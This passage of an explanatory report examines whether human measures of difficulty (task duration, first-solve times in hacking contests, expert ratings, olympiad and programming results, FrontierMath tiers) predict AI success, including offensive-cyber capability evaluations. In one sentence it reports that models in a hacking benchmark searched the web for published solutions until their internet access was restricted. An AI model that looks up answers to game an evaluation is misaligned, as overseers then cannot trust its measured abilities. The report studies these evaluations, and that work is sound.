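Mertens and colleagues did not compare the ratings with real-world results, so the size of this effect is unknown. A stricter pass mark, which counted only a 9 as success, did not make the curve steeper (the slope was 0.21). But this is weak evidence against the explanation, because a rater who overlooks a fault may still give the answer a 9. Human graders are also not always lenient. METR found that software maintainers rejected code that had passed automatic tests.

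Random disagreement between raters would also flatten the curve. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, professionals compared finished work from their own fields, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. Two graders would agree at about that rate if each independently made the wrong choice 18% of the time, and errors at that rate would make the measured fall in success with task length about a third too small. This is only an indication of how much disagreement could matter, because rating a single answer differs from comparing two.

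### A week's work in 700 words

The format of the MIT study may have made long tasks easier for AI than for people. In one four-hour example, the task is to produce a project status presentation of 10 to 12 slides. The prompt supplies the budget, delays, risks and customer's concerns, and the model returns text. A project manager would probably spend much of the four hours collecting those figures and making the slides. The recorded human time may include work the AI did not have to do. This is likely to matter most for the longest tasks.

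Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that the study's lead author warns against concluding that employers could automate the same share of tasks today. Real workplaces may lack the information the examples supplied, or have it in a form that is hard to use. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when their prompts contained less context.

The word limit could also have had the opposite effect, by preventing models from fully answering long tasks. Mertens and colleagues think the limit rarely mattered, because 84% of answers were shorter than 600 words.

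They suspect that the main cause of the flat curve is the nature of the work. Their mathematical account is a version of the chain of steps in which the number of critical steps need not grow in proportion to human time:

number of critical steps = constant × (human time)^γ

The slope is proportional to γ. If γ is 1 for METR's tasks, a task ten times longer has ten times as many critical steps. The MIT slope is a quarter of METR's pooled slope, so γ would be 0.25 for the MIT tasks, and a task ten times longer would have 1.8 times as many critical steps. This estimate assumes that models vary equally in how many steps they can complete in both sets of tasks. It also does not correct for errors in the reported times, which may have lowered one slope more than the other.

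The slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together. It should have been much steeper if the field of work were the reason for the flat curve. This suggests that the format and the grading matter more than the field. For example, describing how to fix a network involves far fewer steps where a mistake would cause failure than actually fixing it does.

Task selection may have flattened the curve further. The GPT-4 check required only a 10% time saving, but each example also had to pass a GPT-5 check that a language model could complete it in text alone. If many long tasks failed these checks because they were hard for AI, the remaining long tasks would be unusually easy. Some of the flattest slopes are in manual occupations such as repair and building maintenance, where only the written part of the job could qualify. Measuring this effect would require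 testing AI on the excluded tasks, many of which are physical.

### The price of a freelance job

According to METR, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, its own benchmark of freelance software jobs. Price seems a convenient substitute for human time, because clients normally pay more for longer jobs. The METR researcher who reported the finding expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and does not know why it failed to predict success.

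Price is a noisy measure of hours because clients may pay extra for urgent work, freelancers may agree a price before they know how long the job will take, and hourly rates vary. This noise should weaken the correlation rather than remove it, unless the jobs cover a narrow range of difficulty or price on that market has little to do with hours. METR gives no figures that help decide between these possibilities.

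The dollar values in GDPval cannot settle the question because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated them by multiplying each task's estimated hours by the occupation's median hourly wage, rather than using market prices. The values therefore rank tasks within an occupation in the same order as the estimated hours. Across occupations, they also reflect differences in pay, and an hour of a lawyer's work is not necessarily harder for AI than an hour of a clerk's.

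### Finished professional work

GDPval is closer to real work than the MIT study because AI has to produce the document, spreadsheet or slides. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations and take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time.

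*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), also from October 2025, reported a far lower success rate on 240 freelance projects, such as animations, building designs and video games. The freelancers who had done the projects reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

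The projects took people about four times as long as the GDPval tasks, but that explains little of the difference in success rates. From GDPval's 47.6%, the MIT slope predicts 43% success on work four times as long, and the steeper slope from the METR example predicts 21%. Mazeika and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks concentrate on software, research and writing, where AI is relatively strong, while much freelance work is in design, audio and video. The two studies also tested different AI systems and used different graders. Still, the comparison suggests that success on seven-hour office tasks should not be used to predict success on 29-hour design projects.

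The Remote Labor Index could not show much about the effect of project length within its sample, because AI failed almost every project, whether the work had taken a freelancer two hours or a hundred. The pass rate was 2.5%, or about six projects.

### What people ask Claude to do

Anthropic looked for the same relationship in real use of its Claude models. It sampled a million conversations from the Claude.ai app and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All were from one week in November 2025, and most used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the AI had succeeded.

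On the API, success fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. If tasks in the second group are about ten times longer than those in the first, the slope is roughly 0.6, between the MIT and METR figures. The fitted line reaches 50% success at 3.5 hours, compared with about two hours for the same model on METR's tasks. In the Claude.ai app, success fell much more slowly, and Anthropic extrapolated that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

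Anthropic suggests that conversation makes long tasks easier because users can break them into steps and correct mistakes as they go. The API sample contains only single requests and answers. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of users also bring different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human help.

Users also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they avoid long tasks that they expect it to fail, the remaining long tasks will be unusually suitable for AI, and the measured success rate will fall too little as tasks get longer. Better models might not raise the measured success rate, because users may give them harder tasks. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

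Claude both estimated the human time and judged whether the task succeeded, which adds further uncertainty. Anthropic mainly checked whether its measures were directionally accurate, not whether they were exact. A long, confused exchange might lead Claude both to overestimate the human time and to mark the task as a failure, which would make the curve too steep.

In these data, too, the kind of task mattered a lot. Claude judged that it had succeeded at 78% of requests for help with everyday personal tasks and 61% of software requests, although the software requests would have taken people less than twice as long. The education needed to understand a request predicted success less well. The success rate in the app was 70% for requests that needed less than a high school education and 66% for those that needed a college degree.

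## First-solve times in hacking competitions

Researchers who need human times for hacking tasks can get many of them for free from competitions. In the usual format, called capture the flag, teams score points by finding and submitting a string of characters (the flag) hidden in each challenge. A challenge's first-solve time is how long the first successful team took. In 2024, first-solve times separated the challenges that AI could sometimes solve from those it could not, but they were useless for ranking the quick challenges.

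### What a first-solve time mixes together

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 challenges for *Cybench* from four competitions, each with at least 500 teams. They preferred first-solve times to the organisers' point values, which are judgements made before anyone competes. The fastest teams also have a reason to hurry, because a first solve can earn extra points or a prize.

The fastest of many teams is usually much faster than a typical one. Suppose a typical team needs two hours for a challenge, and times vary between teams as much as METR's baselines do, with 80% of them within a factor of three of the typical time. If all the teams start at once, the expected first-solve time depends on how many of them are able to solve the challenge:

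| Teams able to solve it | Expected first-solve time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 32 minutes |
| 100 | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7.5 minutes |

More teams can solve easy challenges than hard ones, so this effect shortens the times of easy challenges the most. If 1,000 teams can solve a challenge that typically takes one hour, and only ten can solve one that typically takes ten hours, the expected first-solve times are about 4 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes. The harder challenge still ranks as harder, but a tenfold gap in typical time becomes a 43-fold gap in first-solve time.

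Teamwork can shorten first-solve times further. Three people who divide up a challenge and finish in an hour may have done three hours of work between them.

The contest clock has the opposite effect, because it starts when the organisers release a challenge, not when a team opens it. A team that spends three hours on other problems and then solves a new one in 20 minutes gets a time of 3 hours 20 minutes. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of security challenges, includes an extreme case. People took 41.6 hours on average to solve one challenge, yet 82% of them solved it, and AI models needed about a minute. Given the high solve rate, people probably spent most of those hours on other things.

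Some of Cybench's times are also reconstructions. For the HackTheBox contest, Zhang and colleagues used the earliest solve among the eight teams that completed every challenge, although another team may have been faster. In the HKCert contest, the organisers announced the first solves of one challenge 4 hours 52 minutes after the start. Zhang and colleagues recorded 52 minutes because they assumed, partly from its "easy" label, that the challenge belonged to a second wave released at the four-hour mark. If that assumption is wrong, the true time could be more than five times as long.

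### The 11-minute boundary

Cybench's first-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues gave eight language models one attempt at each challenge, with at most 15 steps and no hints. No model solved any challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. The published results for each challenge show a less tidy picture below that limit:

| Challenge | Contest | First-solve time | Models that solved it (of 8) |
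|---|---|---|---|
| Loot Stash | HackTheBox | 2 minutes | 6 |
| Urgent | HackTheBox | 4 minutes | 0 |
| Skilift | Glacier | 5 minutes | 2 |
| Flag Command | HackTheBox | 6 minutes | 2 |
| Packed Away | HackTheBox | 6 minutes | 7 |
| It Has Begun | HackTheBox | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Dynastic | HackTheBox | 9 minutes | 8 |
| Missing Bits | Glacier | 9 minutes | 0 |
| Glacier Exchange | Glacier | 9 minutes | 0 |
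| Primary Knowledge | HackTheBox | 11 minutes | 4 |
| Eval Me | Sekai | 11 minutes | 1 |
| 29 others | All four | 20 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues write that most attempts at the 11 challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes succeeded, but their table shows 31 successes in 88 attempts, or 35%. All 232 attempts at challenges with longer first-solve times failed. For these models, a long first-solve time therefore predicted failure more reliably than a short one predicted success.

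Among the 11 quick challenges, first-solve time did not predict success. Its rank correlation with the number of models that solved a challenge is about −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few challenges. Every model solved Dynastic, which had a first-solve time of nine minutes, but none solved Urgent, which had a first-solve time of four. Cybench's public leaderboard lists the longest first-solve time among the challenges each model has solved. GPT-4o's is 11 minutes, although it failed the two-minute Loot Stash in the same set of runs.

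The same first-solve time also seems to indicate different levels of difficulty in different contests. Half of the attempts at the quick HackTheBox challenges succeeded, compared with 2 of 24 at the quick Glacier ones, possibly because the HackTheBox times come from teams that had the whole set of challenges to get through. Several minutes may have passed before anyone opened an easy challenge. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since there were only three quick Glacier challenges.

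The boundary looks less sharp when models can earn partial credit. Zhang and colleagues divided each challenge into smaller questions that lead towards the flag, and asked the models these in order. Averaged over challenges and models, 39% of answers were correct on the 11 quick challenges, 28% on challenges with first-solve times between 20 minutes and about an hour, and 18% on longer ones. There were large exceptions here too. The models scored 35% on a challenge that took the first team seven and a half hours, and 3% on one that took 20 minutes.

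The guiding questions also helped models solve challenges beyond the boundary. GPT-4o found the flag in the 52-minute HKCert challenge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three attempts and better access to the command line, solved one with a first-solve time of just over two hours. The human teams had no such guidance, so these results can't be compared directly with theirs.

### Later models

The boundary soon moved, partly because testers let the models take more steps. In 2024, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested a newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with up to 100 steps instead of 15. Zhang and colleagues report that it averaged 26.5% on Cybench, and that the hardest challenge it solved had a first-solve time of 75 minutes. Cybench has 24 challenges with first-solve times of 75 minutes or less, and 26.5% of all 40 challenges is fewer than 11. The model must therefore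 have failed more than half of its attempts at those 24. A tester who assumed that AI masters challenges in order of first-solve time would have greatly overestimated the model.

A year later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of about 82% with a single attempt on a subset of Cybench, according to an Anthropic report cited in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025). Only 11 of the original 40 challenges have first-solve times of 11 minutes or less, so the model must have solved most of the slower ones too, unless the subset left many of them out. The average score does not identify the challenges the model failed, so it cannot show whether the slowest ones were the last to be solved.

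First-solve times and BRIDGE's estimates have an R² of 0.45. By the bell-curve formula, this suggests that first-solve time puts roughly one in four pairs of solved challenges in the wrong order. The error rate is about the same for human completion time on METR's tasks when the shortest ones are left out.

Some of the progress on Cybench may come from models having seen the answers. The challenges date from 2022 to 2024, and the contests published them with solutions. In an earlier study of several hacking benchmarks, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) considered it nearly certain that training data included many of the tasks. Models also searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their internet access.

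On other sets of tasks, AI systems still generally do worse at higher difficulty levels. In the competition described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the best agents solved half of the medium challenges. On the hard challenges, half of the agent-model combinations solved one and the rest solved none. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its test tasks by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, average success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%, and a model first completed expert-level tasks in 2025.

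AI models made rapid progress on the hardest level before they had mastered the easier ones. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, succeeds at them 73% of the time. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports an even faster rise on the company's own hard tasks, from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular used different models and agent software at each date, so better software may account for part of the rise.

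### Time horizons from the fastest teams

In his first study, Peters treated first-solve times as ordinary human times. He applied METR's method to five sets of tasks, ranging from half-second commands to Cybench's 25-hour challenge. Only the Cybench times came from real contests. He estimated the rest with the help of an AI model, using Cybench challenges as reference points for the other two sets of competition tasks.

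The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software. Models succeeded less often on tasks that took humans longer, and the fitted curves had a pseudo-R² between 0.25 and 0.40, which is respectable for yes-or-no outcomes. The horizon doubled about every five months.

A reader objected that first-solve times represent the fastest team rather than a typical expert. Peters agreed and wrote that this "could be a significant contributor" to the low horizons, because he had based his other competition estimates on first-solve times. In the invented example above, the fastest of 100 teams takes about a ninth of the typical time, which would account for nearly the whole gap between his result and METR's. But the horizons may also be low because he gave each model only one attempt at each task, with at most 15 or 25 actions on the competition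 challenges, or because hacking is harder for AI than ordinary programming.

If first-solve times are too short mainly for easy challenges, they also make the time horizon appear to grow faster than it does. Underestimated times for short problems may exaggerate progress on SWE-bench Verified in the same way.

Lyptus Research, a non-profit group that grew out of this work (Peters, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*), ran a larger study in 2026 with ten professional security experts. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, gives human times of 37 minutes to 6.3 hours for the Cybench challenges. If those figures cover all the challenges, the longest takes only about ten times as long as the shortest, compared with 747 times as long by first-solve time.

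The fastest-team effect would produce a difference in this direction, since it shortens the times for easy challenges most, but it cannot explain why the longest time fell from almost 25 hours to 6.3. The contest clock may have included hours when teams were asleep or busy elsewhere. Experts' estimates may also be too close together, as the language models' estimates were in the BRIDGE study. Either way, two challenges with very different first-solve times may need fairly similar amounts of skilled work.

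The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, with these human times, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. That is 30 times the six minutes Peters measured for the best models from about ten months earlier. At the study's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, the horizon should have grown only about 3.4-fold in ten months. Most of the remaining factor of nine presumably comes from changes in the test, including the new human times and a higher limit on how much the models could write. Raising that limit from two million to ten million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon further, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

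### AISI's cyber horizons

AISI uses expert completion times instead of first-solve times. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and has expert estimates for the others. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models are comparable. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

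In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and it is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

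AISI has no tasks long enough to show where the success of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 declines. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

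The token limit matters as much as the choice of human times. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. It also shortened the doubling time from 67–91 days to 40–50 days. A forecast based on the lower limit would have underestimated both the horizon and its growth rate, even with perfect human times.

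AISI tests longer work with two simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish, one of which requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in 3 of 10. The networks are small and undefended, and AISI excludes them from its horizon estimates because two tasks are too few.

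## Solve rates and expert ratings in mathematics and programming contests

Mathematics and programming contests provide several measures of how hard problems are for humans, because many people try each problem and experts rate it. Some of these measures predict AI success far better than others. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, AI success falls even more steeply with human time than it does on METR's tasks. Expert difficulty levels only weakly predicted AI success across 2,000 mathematics questions. In 2024, an AI system solved the olympiad problem that almost no contestant could solve, but failed two others.

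### How contests measure difficulty

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. The solve rate of an IMO problem depends on who tries it. In 2026, five of China's six contestants got full marks on problem 6 (IMO, 2026), but only one of the UK's six did (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026). Solve rates can rank the problems within one contest, but a 10% solve rate at the IMO indicates a very different level of difficulty from a 10% solve rate at a school contest.

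A problem's position is a rougher guide to its difficulty. The organisers normally make problems 1 and 4 the easiest and problems 3 and 6 the hardest, so problems 2 and 5 should be about equally hard. Yet in 2026, 11 of those 12 contestants got full marks on problem 5 and only 7 did on problem 2.

Other measures rely on experts' judgement. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates olympiad problems on his math olympiad hardness scale (MOHS), where 5 is easy for an olympiad and 50 is "brutal". The AoPS levels, from the website Art of Problem Solving, run from 1 for beginners' contests to 10 for the hardest olympiad problems.

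Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, calculates difficulty from results. It gives every contestant a rating, and a problem's rating is roughly that of a contestant who has an even chance of solving it. Under the standard formula for such ratings,

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem rating − contestant rating) / 400))

A contestant rated 2000 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2000 and a 9% chance of solving one rated 2400. The rating system is the Rasch model on a different scale. Problem ratings account for the strength of the contestants, so, unlike raw solve rates, they can be compared across contests.

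### Human time on Project Euler

Each Project Euler problem asks for a single number, which people usually find by simplifying the problem mathematically and then writing a program. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, compared human times with 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026.

The site records the time from a problem's publication to each user's first correct answer. This overstates the solving time of anyone who starts late, so Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times for each problem. Like first-solve times in hacking competitions, this measure reflects the fastest people rather than typical ones. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI.

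Measured time horizons depend heavily on how many solvers are counted. GPT-5.4's 50% horizon is 2.7 hours if only the fastest solver is counted, 4.3 hours with the fastest five, and 107 hours with the fastest 50. The last figure probably includes many hours in which people had not yet started.

The AI results come from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contest problems. They cover 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and supporting software, with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A model could run code up to 200 times per attempt, but in the basic setup it had to give one final answer without learning whether it was right. Not every model tried all 50 problems. These are the results for seven models in the basic setup:

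| Model | Success rate | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (hours) | R² of exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 4.28 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 3.38 | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 88% | 2.57 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1.82 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66% | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

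Human time predicts success on these puzzles very well. In METR's original data, a model's 50% horizon was four to six times its 80% horizon, but for the typical model here it is only about twice as long. The smaller ratio corresponds to a success-duration slope of more than 4, compared with about 2 in the worked example for METR's tasks. If a model solves half of the one-hour puzzles, the fitted curve gives it about a 1% chance on a ten-hour puzzle, whereas a slope of 2 would give it 12%.

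The likely reason is that Project Euler problems are all of the same kind. They are self-contained, have a single checkable answer, and need the same mixture of mathematics and programming. METR's tasks range from hacking challenges to machine learning research, so two of the same length can require entirely different skills.

The strongest models' horizons are less certain than the steep curve makes them appear. For each of the top three models, only three or four of the 50 problems took the fastest people longer than the model's 50% horizon. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. Holmes and Schmitt estimate that the longest horizon doubled about every 75 days, but the trend is based on only seven models.

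The software around a model also affects its horizon. GPT-5's horizon rose from 0.56 to 1.44 hours when MathArena put it in an agent that could make repeated attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because such agents could submit several answers and learn which were wrong.

### Whether success decays exponentially

Holmes and Schmitt also tested the constant failure rate that Ord proposed for METR's tasks. They sorted the problems each model tried into six groups by human time, averaged success within each group, and fitted an exponential curve that starts at 100% for a task of zero length. The median R² across 22 model setups was 0.92. GPT-5.4 had the best fit among the models without extra software, with a half-life of about four hours, and GPT-5.1 had the worst, with an R² of 0.47.

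These R² values make the exponential curve look better than it is, because each comes from at most six group averages. With seven or eight groups instead of six, GPT-5.4's R² drops from 0.99 to between 0.85 and 0.89. Holmes and Schmitt also left out any group in which a model solved no problems, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. For weaker models, this removes the hardest problems, where a bad fit would be easiest to see.

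A constant failure rate also implies that the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. GPT-5.4 has almost exactly this ratio, but the other 16 models in the basic setup have lower ratios, which suggests that their success rates fall more abruptly than an exponential curve. This evidence is weak because a logistic curve fitted to a perfectly exponential decline can also give a ratio below 3.1. Still, an abrupt fall would make sense for puzzles that depend on finding one mathematical simplification, after which little work remains. Holmes and Schmitt consider Project Euler a poor test of the chain-of-steps account for the same reason.

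### Computing effort as a measure of AI difficulty

A success rate cannot distinguish between two problems that a model always solves, but the amount of text the model has to generate can. Holmes and Schmitt divided the tokens from all of a model's attempts at a problem by the number of successes, then fitted

tokens per success = a × (human time)^b

The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that AI's search for proofs slows down faster than people's as proofs get longer, which would make the exponent b greater than 1. Holmes and Schmitt found that b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 setups they analysed. GPT-5.4's b was 0.64, so it uses about 4.4 times as many tokens on a puzzle that takes people ten times as long. Human time explained about half the variation in the logarithm of the number of tokens it used (R² = 0.54).

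The fit includes only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so it does not show that AI overtakes people on the hardest problems. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that most of the effort AI saves may be in the programming, which can take a person hours. A problem that required only mathematical thought might show the pattern Gowers expected.

### Expert levels across 2,000 questions

Expert ratings are much cheaper to collect than human times, but they can be worse predictors of AI success. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 35 models 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions sorted by AoPS level. The rank correlation between level and the models' average accuracy at that level was −0.52.

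This correlation is based on only a few averages. The study reports it as −0.5152 using Spearman's method and −0.5111 using Kendall's, which counts how many pairs are in the expected order. Both values match what ten levels would produce if 34 of the 45 pairs were in the expected order and 11 were reversed. With so few points, chance alone would produce a Spearman correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in eight.

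The correlation across individual questions is more reliable because it uses all 2,000. A question's level correlated at 0.34 with the models' error rate. That is far too high to be chance, but ranking questions by level would still put a little over a third of pairs in the wrong order. If accuracy had fallen steadily with each level, averaging many questions per level should have brought the first correlation close to −1. Either accuracy rises again at some levels, or some levels contain so few questions that their averages are mostly noise.

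The study probably understates how well expert judgement can predict AI success. DeepMath consists mainly of hard questions, and a narrow range of difficulty weakens correlations. Its difficulty levels also come from a language model applying the AoPS standard, not from experienced solvers who worked through each question. Some of the mismatch between level and AI success may reflect errors in those levels.

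### Two olympiads

The IMO offers a more direct check because its problems are new, its solutions are carefully marked and it has hundreds of strong contestants. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems together solved four of the six problems. In 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems. The MOHS ratings and the 2025 subjects in the table come from Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

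| Problem | Usual difficulty | 2024 subject | 2024 AI result | 2025 subject | 2025 MOHS rating | 2025 AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Algebra | Solved | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Medium | Number theory | Solved | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Hard | Combinatorics | Missed | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Easy | Geometry | Solved | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
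| 5 | Medium | Combinatorics | Missed | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Hard | Algebra | Solved | Combinatorics | 50 | Missed |

In 2024, the AI solved a problem that was harder for humans than some it missed. It solved problem 6 but missed problems 3 and 5. According to Google DeepMind, only five contestants solved problem 6, which is less than 1% of the 609 listed on the IMO's *Results* page. The MOHS ratings show the same pattern, since the hardest problem the AI solved is rated 40 and one it missed is rated 35.

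However, the AI systems did not work under contest conditions. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. Extra time would help a system that searches through many possible proofs, and it might help more on some problems than on others.

In 2025, AI success matched the order of human difficulty. The five solved problems are rated 25 or less, and the missed one is rated 50. Contestants' average scores support a similar view, according to a blog post quoted on Hacker News (2026). By that measure, among problems in the two hard positions since 2000, problem 3 was the easiest and problem 6 was the fourth hardest.

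But such a wide gap makes the 2025 contest an easy test for any measure of difficulty. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the results could not show whether AI would have missed a problem rated 35 while solving one rated 40, as it did the year before. Epoch AI likewise argues that the contest revealed little about AI's abilities, because earlier systems had already solved problems at least as hard as the five.

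The 2025 AI solutions were also marked less formally than the contestants' solutions. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives at the closing party asking coordinators (the people who agree the marks) to judge AI solutions on the spot, without the usual discussion.

Medals don't show these differences between problems. The 2024 system solved four problems completely and scored 28 points, one point short of gold. The 2025 models solved five and scored 35, exactly the gold boundary that year. A tester who tracked only medals would see steady improvement and miss that the older system had solved a problem rated 15 points higher than any the newer models solved.

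### Subject against solve rate

The AI systems solved only one of the four problems in the table that involve combinatorics (counting or arranging objects), but they solved all eight of the others. If the three misses had fallen at random among the 12 problems, all three would have been in combinatorics only about 2% of the time.

For 2024, subject explains the misses better than solve rate. Based on solve rate, problem 6 should have been the first that the AI failed to solve, whereas subject correctly separates the two misses from the four successes. The need for an unexpected idea doesn't explain the misses either, because AlphaProof solved problem 2, for which Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, knew of no solution that avoids one particular idea.

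Difficulty alone can explain the 2025 result. Problem 6 was by far the hardest, and the models solved the other problem with a combinatorial element. The evidence cannot settle the matter, because there were only twelve problems, the AI systems differed between the two years and, especially, the pattern became apparent only after the results were known.

Problem 1 of 2025 is better evidence that a problem's subject matters. It is about lines that cover a triangular arrangement of points, and it was the easiest problem of the year for people, with a rating of 5. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Google's and OpenAI's experimental models used paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. Epoch AI suggests that language models lack spatial intuition and therefore need longer arguments.

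No publicly available model that MathArena tested solved problem 1, the easiest for people, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, the second hardest, rated 25, in one of its four tries. For these weaker models, the order of difficulty of the two problems was reversed. The stronger experimental models solved both, so the reversal did not appear in their results.

### Programming contests

Codeforces ratings predicted model success well in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark that sorts recent contest problems into rating bands. Without external tools, the best model of mid-2025 solved 53% of the problems rated between 2000 and 3000 on its first attempt, and none of those rated above 3000.

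By the rating formula, a person with an even chance of solving a problem rated 2500 would solve only about 3% of problems rated 3100, so a score of zero on the hardest problems does not mean that they present a special barrier to AI. Apart from rating, the type of problem also mattered. Models did better on problems that mainly required programming a known method carefully than on those that required a new observation or the analysis of many separate cases.

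A few months later, AI systems took on the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three students have five hours for 12 problems. The best team solved 11. The results for the AI systems are the companies' own accounts:

| Entrant | The problem that no team solved | The 11 other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best student team | Missed | Solved 11 |
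| OpenAI's models | Solved | Solved 11 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Solved | Solved 9 |

Gemini's result is another difficulty inversion, since it solved the one problem that no team solved but missed two that student teams did solve. However, a solve rate of zero in this contest does not necessarily mean that a problem is extremely hard. The members of each team share one computer, and a team may skip a long problem because it expects to score more on others. An AI system that can work on all the problems at once does not have to make that choice.

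It is hard to infer the order of difficulty from OpenAI's perfect score because there are no failures to compare, but the number of submissions gives a hint. OpenAI reported that its first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the remaining problem, which it called the hardest, took nine submissions.

### FrontierMath's tiers

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has harder problems than any student contest. Mathematicians wrote the problems and sorted them into four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem in the benchmark takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Problems in the hardest tier take up to several weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

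GPT-5.4 Pro solved a smaller share of the FrontierMath problems rated harder, but the tiers overlapped a lot in how difficult they were for the model. It solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Given one random problem from Tiers 1–3 and another from Tier 4, the model would solve only the easier-rated one about 31% of the time and only the harder-rated one about 19% of the time. It would solve both or neither the other half of the time.

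On the problems that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% in Tier 4 and 42% in the easier Tiers 1–3. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of its problems and solutions. The higher Tier 4 rate could easily be chance, because it comes from only 20 problems.

Faulty problems make the tiers harder to compare. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5, together 43% of the original problems in those tiers. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, or 38% of the originals. As with the broken tests in SWE-bench Verified, some earlier failures in both groups were probably unrelated to difficulty.

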